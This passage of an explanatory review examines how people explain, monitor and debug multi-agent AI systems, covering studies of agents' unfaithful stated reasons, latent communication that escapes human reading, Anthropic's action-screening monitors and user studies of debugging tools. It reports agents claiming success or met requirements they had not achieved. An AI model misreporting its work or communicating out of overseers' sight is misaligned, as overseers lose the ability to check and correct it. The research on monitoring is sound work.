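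| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalized, by fixed rules | Rationalized, by language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shared cards | 1,533 | 15% | 31% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 27% | 61% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 33% | 64% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 39% | 65% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex. The language model flagged 77% of high-risk moves, compared with 38% of other moves. If explanations of insurance decisions follow the same pattern, they would be least faithful for the disputed claims where people most need them.

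However, the paper reports that the auditors became less reliable after the first stage, so some of the increase could be auditing error. The fixed rules flagged every high-risk move, which suggests that they partly measure whether a move was sensible. Neither auditor could observe what had caused a move, so the audit may fail an agent that honestly reports a bad reason and pass one that invents a good reason. The percentages are therefore evidence that the explanations were poor, but not necessarily that they were false.

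Another part of the experiment tested causes directly. The agents kept written profiles of their opponents, with scores from 0 to 1 for traits such as aggressiveness. The researchers changed one score, left everything else in the input alone and had the agent decide again. They moved a score $p$ to $p'$ using

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\delta,$$

with $\delta=2.5$ for an increase. A score of 0.5 therefore rose to 0.92. Changing the score for aggressiveness altered the agent's move in 26% of cases, and 89% of the changes went in the direction the researchers expected. They repeated each condition 50 times and also reran the original decisions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The agents did use their notes, although most individual decisions stayed the same even after a large change to a score.

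The notes were sometimes hard to interpret. The models came to agree about which opponents were aggressive, but not about which were tolerant of risk, apparently because they interpreted "risk" differently. Similarly, if a fraud agent reports "high risk" to an orchestrator built on another model, the two agents could interpret the phrase differently even though the log and the message are both accurate.

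In a separate poker study, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) checked whether an agent's conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its action followed from its conclusion. The problems were mostly in the first step. Sometimes the agent stated a rule, estimated the inputs correctly and then reached a conclusion that contradicted the rule. With Claude Haiku, these mistakes made up about a third of the errors that Wang could interpret, and nearly all of them were too cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut such mistakes from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so they weren't simply due to a lack of ability.

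An operator can catch this kind of error from the text alone. Suppose a policy agent writes that the limit is 14 days and the customer took seven, then recommends refusal for lateness. Ordinary software could flag the contradiction. If nobody catches the error, other agents may rely on it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that unfaithful reasoning can enter an agent's memory and spread.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) gave models choices between gambles. Requesting a one-sentence explanation made most models' choices more rational, but requesting a full mathematical explanation often made them less rational than the short one did. Both kinds of explanation made Claude 4.5 Haiku's choices less rational. If an insurer turns on explanations only for an audit, the audited decisions may therefore differ from the ones its customers received.

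### Looking inside a system of several models

Researchers can measure what affected a model's output instead of asking the model for its reasons. SHAP, described earlier, is one common method. LIME, another, makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the prediction. Both work best on one model that makes one prediction.

Chaduvula and colleagues tested how stable such scores are on the simple task of deciding whether job advertisements were for IT work. When they slightly altered the data, the ranking of important words stayed largely the same for a model based on word counts (a correlation of 0.86) but changed more for a small neural network (0.61).

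To use SHAP on an agent, researchers first had to simplify its runs. A language model marked each of 50 airline customer-service runs for six kinds of fault, such as calling a tool incorrectly. The researchers then trained a small statistical model to predict success from those marks and applied SHAP to it, so the scores explained that model's predictions rather than the agent's choices. Incorrect tool calls ranked as the third most influential fault. But runs with incorrect tool calls succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 57% for runs without them, perhaps because agents made these errors while attempting more. A developer who saw only the importance score might try to fix a fault that wasn't causing failures.

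Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for circuits, sets of internal parts that together produce a behaviour. In one technique, activation patching, they copy internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. For the refused airline refund, a researcher might find a version of the prompt that makes the fare agent mention the illness exception. She could then copy values from that run into the original one, a layer at a time, until the exception appeared in the message. This could help explain why the model dropped a passage it had received, which the trace did not show.

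Patching needs access to the model's internals, which a company doesn't have if it buys an agent or uses a model through a provider. Wang and colleagues also cite work showing that patching results depend on how researchers set up the test and can be misleading. The method also takes a lot of work, because a circuit explains only one prediction. The orchestrated insurance claim took 14 model calls, and if each produced 300 tokens, there would be 4,200 predictions to explain, possibly from several models. It would be sensible to use patching to examine a single step after reruns had shown that it mattered.

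Explaining each part separately wouldn't explain the whole system. Zhu and colleagues imagine someone investigating a failure with a heat map of the image regions that affected one component, a list of the words another weighted heavily, and a log of tool calls. These have no common unit, so the investigator can't add them up to find out which component caused the failure. A live system is harder to investigate because it handles many customers' requests at once, and one request may fail because another was competing for the same resources.

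### Agents that don't write to each other

The hopeful argument depends on agents communicating in language. Some newer systems have agents exchange the numbers inside their models instead, because text is slow to produce, can be vague, and loses information whenever an agent summarises what it knows.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called LatentMAS. Normally a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and software uses it to pick the next token. Instead of picking a token, LatentMAS adjusts the hidden state to fit the model's input format and feeds it back in, for up to 80 steps. The agent then passes on its key-value cache, which stores calculations from its input and from these steps. The next agent adds this cache to its own and continues, and only the last agent writes text.

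On nine benchmarks, Zou and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 14.6%, four times the speed, and at least 70% fewer output tokens. The gains varied by test. On one set of easy science questions, a team built on the model Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower with hidden states (98.8%) than with text (99.1%), but hidden states reduced the tokens used from 2,085 to 490.

Hidden-state communication could prevent some of the failures described earlier. The fare agent's message left out the exception for illness, but its cache would have included the calculations from both passages, so the orchestrator could still have used them. But without a written message, the operator would lose the clue that the fare agent had treated the ticket as non-refundable. In a four-agent LatentMAS team, she could read the instructions and the final answer, but not the exchanges between the agents.

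She could save the hidden states but couldn't read them, and translating them into words might not help. Zou and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, one hidden step in a 14-billion-parameter model can carry as much information as 471 tokens, so forty steps could require nearly 19,000 tokens of text. These figures are theoretical capacities, and the useful content may be much smaller.

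Other designs send different kinds of numbers. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), an agent passes its hidden states to another agent, which uses a small trained component to interpret them. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) uses a separate network to identify which "thoughts" agents share and which are private, then passes them to the relevant agents. If the model's internals aren't available, the method can instead use a numerical summary of the text the agent writes, though the next agent doesn't receive the text itself.

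Researchers can still run experiments on messages they can't read. For the insurance claim, they could replace the evidence agent's hidden message with one from an unrelated claim. If the orchestrator made the same decision every time, the details of this claim probably hadn't reached it through that message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) compares messages in controlled experiments to test whether the receiving agent uses the information in them. The value of the specific content varied widely between models and tasks, and similar overall scores could hide opposing effects. A better score therefore doesn't prove that agents are sending each other useful information.

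Single models may also do more of their work without words. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra used looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing output. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

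### Proposals for explaining the whole system

Two papers from the Vector Institute in Canada propose explaining the whole run instead of each model separately. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest a "Minimal Explanation Packet" containing an explanation, the evidence behind it, and checks of its reliability. For the refused refund, the explanation might be that the fare agent omitted the exception. The evidence might be the two retrieved passages and the message the agent sent, and the check might be the results of rerunning the case with the exception restored.

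They tested part of this with their fault checks, on 50 airline tasks and 33 web tasks. The link between losing track of the task and failing came from the airline runs. The web tasks are much weaker evidence, because only two of the 33 runs succeeded. Each run had a single agent, so the experiment didn't test whether the packet could explain a failure between agents. The results also don't cover the reruns, which would provide better evidence of cause than the fault checks.

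Zhu and colleagues propose tools that would trace causes across many steps, separate overlapping requests and show how agents affected each other. They want developers to test these tools on systems with planted failures and judge them by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures. They also call for regulations that require companies to explain sequences of decisions and patterns of interaction. Their paper contains no experiments. Other researchers have since built collections of planted failures, such as Who&When Pro, but these test whether a method finds the planted failure, not whether a person can use the explanation.

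Zhu and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Been Kim and others to have the model explain its decisions in conversation, adjusting its explanations to what the user knows and finds confusing. This could suit the homeowner much better than a trace. But two people who asked different questions might get different explanations of the same refusal, and the model's answers could be as unfaithful as any other stated reason.

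## Reports from companies that build and run agent systems

Benchmarks test agents on tasks that researchers have chosen. Companies also see how agents behave when customers choose the tasks, though they decide which results to publish. In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that developers should normally use a single agent. The next day, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account of a team of agents that customers were already using.

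### How Anthropic's research system divides a question

Anthropic's Research feature answers questions that need many searches. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan separately, because the system cuts off the agent's history beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, typically three to five at once, and gives each one part of the question. Each subagent searches, judges the results, searches again and sends back a condensed report. The lead agent reads the reports and either creates more subagents or stops. Another agent then matches the claims in the finished text to their source documents.

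This is a centralised topology in which the lead agent waits for its subagents to finish before continuing. It can't redirect them while they work, they can't coordinate with each other, and one slow search can delay the whole system.

In an internal Anthropic test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores or the number of questions. If the 90.2% is a relative gain on a percentage score, the single agent scored at most 52.6%. The gain could then be from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 76%, which would mean very different things to a customer.

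One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. The work can be divided by company, and the single agent failed because it searched slowly, one search after another. The best team of agents in Kim and colleagues' experiments had a much smaller gain on web search, the benchmark closest to this kind of work.

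The team also used much more computation. According to Anthropic, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. The company attributes most of the benefit to these extra tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Token count, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together accounted for 95%.

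The comparison therefore doesn't establish that dividing the work is better than giving one agent the same number of tokens. However, a single agent may be unable to use four times the tokens because its history fills up, and giving each subagent a separate history gets around that limit. A fairer test would let the single agent search for longer and clear old material from its history as it went, but Anthropic reports no such test. It found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did, so an operator might gain more from a better model than from extra searching.

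Anthropic recommends teams of agents only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost. It advises against them for tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other's work. In 2025 it said most programming tasks were of this kind.

### Small faults and missing causes

Early versions of the system created as many as 50 subagents for a simple question and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. A single agent can also search for too long, but this kind of duplication occurs only when several agents work in parallel.

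Repetition and failing to stop, both common in the older systems that the MAST catalogue covered, also occur in newer ones. Anthropic's engineers responded by rewriting the instructions. The lead agent now has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on sources and clear boundaries. The instructions call for one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison. But the engineers also found that small changes to the lead agent could unpredictably alter how its subagents behaved.

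Anthropic reports that errors compound, because a fault that would be minor in ordinary software can send an agent down an entirely different path, which its later steps then follow. Its engineers save checkpoints so that a run can resume from the point of failure. They also tell an agent when a tool is failing so it can try something else, which they say works surprisingly well. The post supports both halves of the theory, since faults carry forward and agents sometimes recover from them, but it gives no error rates, so it can't be used to test the formula for errors along a chain. Most of it would also apply to a single agent on a long task.

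Anthropic also found that two runs with identical prompts could take different routes to a good answer, one searching three sources and another ten. Testers couldn't grade a run against a list of expected steps, so they had a language model score the final report for accuracy, citations, completeness, choice of sources and efficient use of tools. People still caught problems the automated tests missed, such as early agents favoring web pages designed to rank highly in searches over more authoritative academic papers.

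When users complained that agents weren't finding "obvious information", the engineers couldn't tell why. An agent might have written a bad query or chosen a poor source, or a tool might have failed, and all three could leave the same gap in the answer. The engineers added full tracing of live runs, which they say let them diagnose failures and fix them systematically. They also monitor patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions without reading the contents of users' conversations.

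This seems more optimistic than the results of the attribution benchmarks, where methods usually missed the step at fault even with a complete trace. The two findings are compatible because the engineers were looking for faults that recurred across many runs. Explaining why one user's search failed is harder, and the post doesn't report how often the engineers could have done so.

Some of Anthropic's advice would also help an investigator. A subagent can save its full work in a file and send the lead agent a reference to it, so that less is lost in summaries. If the airline's fare agent had done this, the orchestrator could have opened the file and found the exception for illness. Anthropic's way of releasing updates makes investigation harder. The company keeps the old and new versions running side by side because agents may be in the middle of a task, so an investigator would need to know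 which version handled the run.

### Cognition's case against splitting the work

Yan begins with a request to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first builds scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces.

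Yan recommends that agents share full traces instead of single messages, because copying the user's request to both subagents can leave out context they need. In a real product, he writes, the request usually comes out of a long conversation, and the orchestrator may have used several tools before deciding how to divide it. Any detail from that history could affect what a subtask means.

Even that isn't enough if the subagents work at the same time. Neither can see what the other is doing, so the bird and the background may both fit the request but have different visual styles. According to Yan, every action contains unstated decisions, and parallel agents can make conflicting ones. The inventory and pricing agents in the retro console example failed this way.

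His default is one agent that does everything in order. When its history becomes too long, a separate model compresses it into the important events and decisions. He admits that this is hard to get right. The compression also weakens his case somewhat, because it can lose the same exception that a message between agents would lose.

Yan supports the argument with examples rather than measurements. In 2024, many programming tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread descriptions that were slightly ambiguous, and by 2025 a single model more often did both jobs. Yan also notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at that time used subagents mainly to answer questions and never ran them in parallel with the main agent. These examples make the problem believable, but they don't show how often it occurs or how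 it compares with the mistakes of a single agent. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence, since all the agent teams they tested did worse than a single agent on a task where each step constrained the next.

The two companies disagreed less than Yan's title suggests. Both thought programming was a poor fit for teams of agents. Anthropic's subagents mostly read, while those in Yan's examples write, and two searches for different facts can't conflict the way two edits to one program can. Yan kept to his position in a public session that September, recorded in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025).

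### What Cognition changed

Ten months after his original post, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition was successfully running teams of agents in which one agent made the changes and the others gave advice or criticism. He still advised against having several agents write in parallel.

In one such arrangement, a second agent, Devin Review, checks the code that Devin writes. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. The pair work best when the reviewer starts with no shared context, although Yan had earlier told builders to share as much as possible. He gives two reasons. Models reason less well as their histories grow, so a reviewer that sees only the changes reasons better than an agent that has been working for hours. A reviewer that hasn't read the instructions may also question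 an insecure design that the user asked for. Devin then uses its knowledge of the instructions to decide which of the reported bugs to fix.

The review clearly catches bugs, but the figures don't establish that a second agent is needed to catch them. Yan doesn't report how many bugs the reviewer misses, how many of its reports are wrong, or what Devin would find if it cleared its history and reread its own code. He argues that two agents built on one model aren't biased the way one person doing both jobs would be. A fresh history may well remove mistakes caused by a long, cluttered one, but it can't remove those that come from the model's training, which Yan assumes is good.

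Cognition also let a small, fast model call a larger one when a task became difficult. This didn't work well with the company's own model, SWE-1.5, which was poor at judging when to call the larger model and what question to send. If an important file hadn't been opened, the larger model tended to guess at its contents instead of telling the smaller model to read it. Yan reports "real gains" from pairing strong models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but gives no figures. His admission that SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough is more convincing, since Cognition had no commercial reason to invent it.

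For larger jobs, a manager agent divides the work among several copies of Devin. Manager agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little information on, and they assumed that the other agents had the same context. Agents that found something the others needed didn't pass it on unless the developers had specifically set them up to do so. Withheld information was rare in the MAST catalogue, but Yan now describes all the open problems as problems of communication. It isn't obvious how dividing the work this way fits his rule about a single writer, since several agents may be changing code for the same product.

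Anthropic has also moved further into programming with teams of agents. Yan mentions a project in which many agents built a C compiler, a program of about 100,000 lines that translates C code into machine instructions. He notes that success is simple to test in such showpiece projects, while most software depends on judgements about what users want.

### What other companies had deployed by late 2025

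Anthropic and Cognition are specialists, so their systems may not be typical. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in full use or in a pilot. All questions were optional, so many results rest on far fewer responses.

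| Result for deployed systems | Share | Systems with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 steps before needing a person's input | 46.7% | 60 |
| 5 to 10 steps | 21.7% | 60 |
| Tens of steps | 16.7% | 60 |
| No limit on steps | 6.7% | 60 |
| People help check the quality of outputs | 74.2% | 31 |
| A language model judges outputs | 51.6% | 31 |

About two-thirds of the systems could take no more than ten steps by themselves. Teams often set these limits to keep the system reliable and its costs down. The question about checking covered any method that gave developers confidence in their system, so the 74% doesn't mean that a person approved every decision. With only 31 answers, chance alone could move that figure by about 15 percentage points either way.

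Pan and colleagues don't report what share of the surveyed systems were multi-agent, but five of the 20 interviewed teams had such systems. Four had an agent that divided requests among specialised agents, and the fifth had some agents produce work and others verify it. Of 22 deployed systems, 59% combined two or more models, but this doesn't measure how many were multi-agent. Some did so to turn text into speech, and others kept an old model running because instructions written for it would not have worked with a newer one.

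Sixteen of the 20 teams used a mostly fixed order of work. One insurance system always looked up the coverage, then reviewed whether a treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks. A model had some freedom within each stage, for example to decide whether a case needed a person, but the design explained why the risk check came last. Only 7.5% of the surveyed systems mainly served other software or agents instead of people. At the end of 2025, large groups of freely interacting agents seem to have been much more common in research papers than in ordinary businesses.

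Developers in the survey also ranked five groups of challenges, and 37.9% put core technical performance first, which includes reliability and speed. Transparency and governance, the group that contains explainability, ranked low. This is some evidence that explaining decisions isn't the main obstacle for people who build agents. But these developers mostly ran short, supervised processes in which there was less to explain, and the survey didn't include customers. Pan and colleagues also caution that a low rank doesn't mean a problem has been solved.

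The sample isn't representative of all companies, because researchers recruited people through events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and through professional networks. The main results also don't include teams whose agents failed before reaching a pilot. Fewer than four in ten respondents had compared their agent with ordinary software or human workers. Of those who had, 83% preferred the agent, but they were judging systems they had helped to build.

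The results may also be out of date. Systems still in development were allowed more steps than deployed ones, and some of them have probably reached customers since. Yan reports that use of Devin by Cognition's largest customers grew about eightfold in the six months to April 2026, though he doesn't give the starting figure.

### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic reported the largest figure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company announced in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000.

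This figure measures activity rather than the size of a team. The reports don't include how many of the agents exchanged messages, and 30,000 agents working separately would interact no more than 30,000 customers using separate chats. The figure is also weak evidence about other companies, because Anthropic develops the model and has unusually easy access to it.

Outsiders also have no way to check this figure. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the evidence on how far AI is automating its own development depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic sells agents, so it has reasons to publish a high figure, but it published this one alongside a call for more public scrutiny of the industry.

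The monitoring figures are more useful for judging whether people can follow agents' actions at this scale. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that software screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it screened more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. If the billion decisions and the 30,000 agents belong to the same platform, each agent averaged about 45 decisions an hour. The share blocked isn't an error rate, because it leaves out any harmful action the monitor allowed and includes any safe action it stopped.

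A separate system reviews activity afterwards, partly to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The experts who built the MAST catalogue needed at least 48 minutes for each trace. At that speed, reading a week's flagged transcripts would take 80,000 hours, or a full working week for 2,000 people.

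## Studies of people following and debugging agents, and the records they have

Nobody could read transcripts at that rate, and developers often don't read everything even when there is far less to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described spot-checking their agents' work and relying on rules of thumb. Partial reading may be enough if people notice the problems in what they do read, and several small studies have tested whether they do.

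### Editing a message and continuing from there

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) began the research for *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* by interviewing five Microsoft developers who had built multi-agent systems. The developers usually saved all the messages to one text file and read it after the run. A single task could produce 50 to 100 messages or more. To test a fix, they had to restart the run and wait for the agents to reach the same point, and they had to do this several times because the error didn't always recur.

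The researchers built AGDebugger to shorten this process. It saves each agent's state before every message, so a developer can go back to a message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there. She could delete "unless the customer has an endorsement" from the policy agent's report on the homeowner's claim and see whether the orchestrator still sent a question about an endorsement. The saved state is approximate. A web-browsing agent's saved state includes the page's address and scroll position but not the state of the website's server. AGDebugger also can't undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an email.

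Six people with computer science backgrounds first used the tool to diagnose two failed runs of Magentic-One. In one run, the agents exchanged 71 messages totaling more than 6,000 words while looking for a baseball player's 1977 statistics. Each participant had 15 minutes per run and used the full tool for one run and a version without editing for the other. They spent about ten minutes reading before they changed anything. Epperson and colleagues judged the descriptions of the errors to be equally good with both versions, but five of the six participants preferred the full tool.

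Eight other people then had 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer. They knew the answer and had a list of the errors the first group had found. Two succeeded. Of the group's 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the web agent to sort a table before reading its first row. Both people who succeeded had edited messages near the start of the run. Later edits seemed to have less effect, perhaps because the model's input still contained so many earlier messages.

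Some edits failed because the participants didn't know how the agents worked. They asked the web agent to visit three sites, but it could carry out only one step per instruction. None of the participants changed an agent's standing instructions or model, and their comments suggested that they were afraid of breaking something.

They rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, but were often unsure whether an edit had worked, since a new run could differ even without one. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) recommends checking after a rerun that the cause of the original failure is gone, instead of relying on a successful result. With AGDebugger, the developer has to make that check. The two successes here are less likely to be luck, because Magentic-One had consistently failed on both questions. A placebo test like the one Canale and Soulis used would have been better evidence.

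### A tool for people who are not specialists

Designers and analysts now set up agents too, and a debugger for programmers may not suit them. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people at a multinational company for *XAGEN*, two of whom were experts in other fields with little knowledge of AI. All 12 described a steep learning curve. One person had to add logging by hand because the existing logs left out necessary information, and another sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix. A third couldn't tell whether a bad result came from an agent or from the ordinary code that passed its output to the next agent. Agents also tended to keep going after something had gone wrong, so a completed run hadn't necessarily worked.

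XAGEN turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. For each task, a language model judges whether the output meets the goal and gives a reason. Users can comment on an output, and their comments influence later judgements. They can also edit the agents' instructions and rerun the workflow.

Eight people from the same company, with varied experience of AI development, compared XAGEN with raw logs and a commercial monitoring product. They had to improve two workflows that the researchers had deliberately set up badly. One produced a poor web page, and the other produced a literature review whose summary table listed little more than authors, years and links. They rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. Their favorite feature was the flowchart. They liked the comment feature least, partly because the 20-minute sessions left little time to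 use it.

These were all opinions. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone found the right fault or how long it took, but they plan to. They also didn't test how often the judging model was right, although some participants copied its reasons directly into the agents' instructions. In the attribution benchmarks, language models did poorly at finding the step at fault. XAGEN's judge has an easier task because it checks one output against a stated goal, but an output can also fail because an earlier agent supplied bad information. The results also don't separate specialists from other users, so they don't show whether the tool works for the people it was meant to help.

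### Tests with a right answer

Other researchers have scored how well people understood agents' runs. In *AgentStepper* (2026), 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates answered 14 questions about a programming agent's run and then looked for bugs in two other agents. Half used an interactive debugger and half used log files. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people looked up information in agents' runs. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had 12 employees of a technology company judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct. For *DiLLS* (2026), Sheng, Lin and colleagues had 12 developers diagnose failed Magentic-One runs, using either plain logs or summaries at three levels of detail.

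| Study | What the researchers counted | Usual display | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentStepper* | Score on questions about a run (median) | 64% | 67% |
| *AgentStepper* | Bugs correctly identified | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| *AgentGUI* | Correct answers when looking up information | 80% | 93% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Correct judgements of the agent's answer | 73% | 77% |
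| Sheng and colleagues | Faults reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |

The better displays helped people look things up, but the evidence that they helped people find causes is weaker. The clearest case is a bug from the *AgentStepper* study in which an agent's tool reported success, although the agent's change had never reached the code. People with log files could read the success message, while those with the debugger could also see that the files hadn't changed. Three of five people with the debugger found this bug, compared with one of six without it, and the numbers were the same for the second bug. The paper reports both differences as statistically significant, but an exact test on such small groups gives a p-value of about 0.24 for each.

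Sheng and colleagues had no list of the true faults, so some of the extra faults people reported may not have been real. All three people who examined a run agreed on 58% of the faults reported with the summaries and 20% of those reported with plain logs. People's confidence also rose with the summaries, from 3.4 to 4.5 out of 5. The higher agreement could mean that their reports were more accurate, or they may have agreed because they read the same labels, since the summaries also marked which actions had failed.

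Greater confidence is a problem if accuracy doesn't rise with it. In the test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the new display listed what the answer had to satisfy, with a green tick for each requirement the agent reported meeting. Accuracy with the new and old displays differed by only two judgements out of 48. But when people wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick. The new display did cut the average time people needed to recognise a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230.

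In an earlier study by the same team, people often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the process and 65% when they had a list of requirements. The two displays came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap, but the result is a reason to be careful about XAGEN's most popular feature. A flowchart of the homeowner's claim would show a sensible series of searches and reports even if the evidence agent had misread a date.

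People also miss errors while they are working with an agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to use one to compare the costs of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six of them, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right total.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who supervised a programming agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks didn't catch. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects and stayed highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A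 wrongly refused insurance claim is usually a silent defect too, because the refusal letter arrives on time and gives a plausible reason.

All of these studies were small, and most participants worked in technology or studied computing. None of the studies tested whether a customer could use a trace or summary to understand a decision about her own case.

### What a standard trace contains

People debugging an agent can only find what its record includes. OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets common formats for monitoring software, publishes conventions for recording what language models and agents do. In a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes these conventions as essentially the tracing infrastructure that courts would need to decide who is liable.

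The basic unit is a span, which records one operation, its start and end times, and the span that started it. All spans from one request share a trace identifier. The table shows an invented sample from the homeowner's claim, covering the orchestrator's first model call and the policy agent's first report. In the conventions, "chat" means a call to a model.

| Span | Started by | Operation | Agent, model or tool | Seconds | Tokens in / out |
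|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | invoke_agent | Orchestrator | 38.0 | – |
| 2 | 1 | chat | Model A | 3.1 | 1,850 / 210 |
| 3 | 1 | invoke_agent | Policy agent | 8.2 | – |
| 4 | 3 | chat | Model B | 1.9 | 640 / 45 |
| 5 | 3 | execute_tool | Policy search | 0.6 | – |
| 6 | 3 | chat | Model B | 2.1 | 2,100 / 50 |
| 7 | 3 | execute_tool | Policy search | 0.5 | – |
| 8 | 3 | chat | Model B | 2.8 | 3,400 / 60 |

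A developer can see that the policy agent searched twice, then read 3,400 tokens and wrote a 60-token report, but not whether the report contained the word "unless", on which the whole decision depended. The versions of the conventions published in 2025 leave out instructions, messages, tool inputs and tool results by default, because these can be very long and often contain personal data. If the insurer chooses to record them, she can compare the clause the search returned with the agent's report.

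Even then, the trace is missing details that matter for a rerun. It includes the model's name, but a provider may update a model without changing the name. It doesn't preserve the claims database as it was that day. Unless the insurer's developers add their own spans, it also won't show that ordinary code shortened the report before the orchestrator received it.

Many companies record less than this. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, writes that they often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, or the thresholds and later processing that shaped the result. A system may behave differently months after passing its tests, and without a record of changes, the company may be unable to establish which version made a disputed decision.

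### When no company has the whole record

An insurer that buys its fraud check from another firm has a record of only its question and the answer, such as "high risk". Suppose the fraud firm's agent also consults a third company's agent about the homeowner's address. The fraud firm has records of its own agent's work and the reply about the address, but only the third company has a record of the search that produced that reply. If the companies pass a shared trace identifier with each request, an investigator can match their records later, but she would first have to get all three companies to hand them over.

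The homeowner will ask the insurer for an explanation. Piernot points out that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence it needs. Srinivasan adds that a company may not even know which other agents worked on its behalf, because an orchestrator can choose them during the run.

She argues that liability rules assume one developer builds a system, one company deploys it and a user directs it. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That works well enough with one system, but the law doesn't settle how to divide the blame when three companies' agents are involved.

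Older legal rules have similar problems. The rules for defective components are written for manufacturers that choose their parts in advance, but an orchestrator may pick another company's agent while it is working. An employer's liability for its workers depends on whether it authorised what they did, and here perhaps nobody approved the particular combination of agents. A court could hold several companies jointly liable, but to divide the damages it would need to know what each agent contributed.

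Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She also wants a standard way to identify agents and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. This would most directly help the person harmed, who could make a claim without first tracing the fault through three companies.

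Handoff logs would be fairly easy to keep, since each company already has the messages it sends and receives. Keeping them wouldn't require the fraud firm to reveal its methods. The logs therefore wouldn't explain why its agent answered "high risk", but they would establish which company has to explain it.

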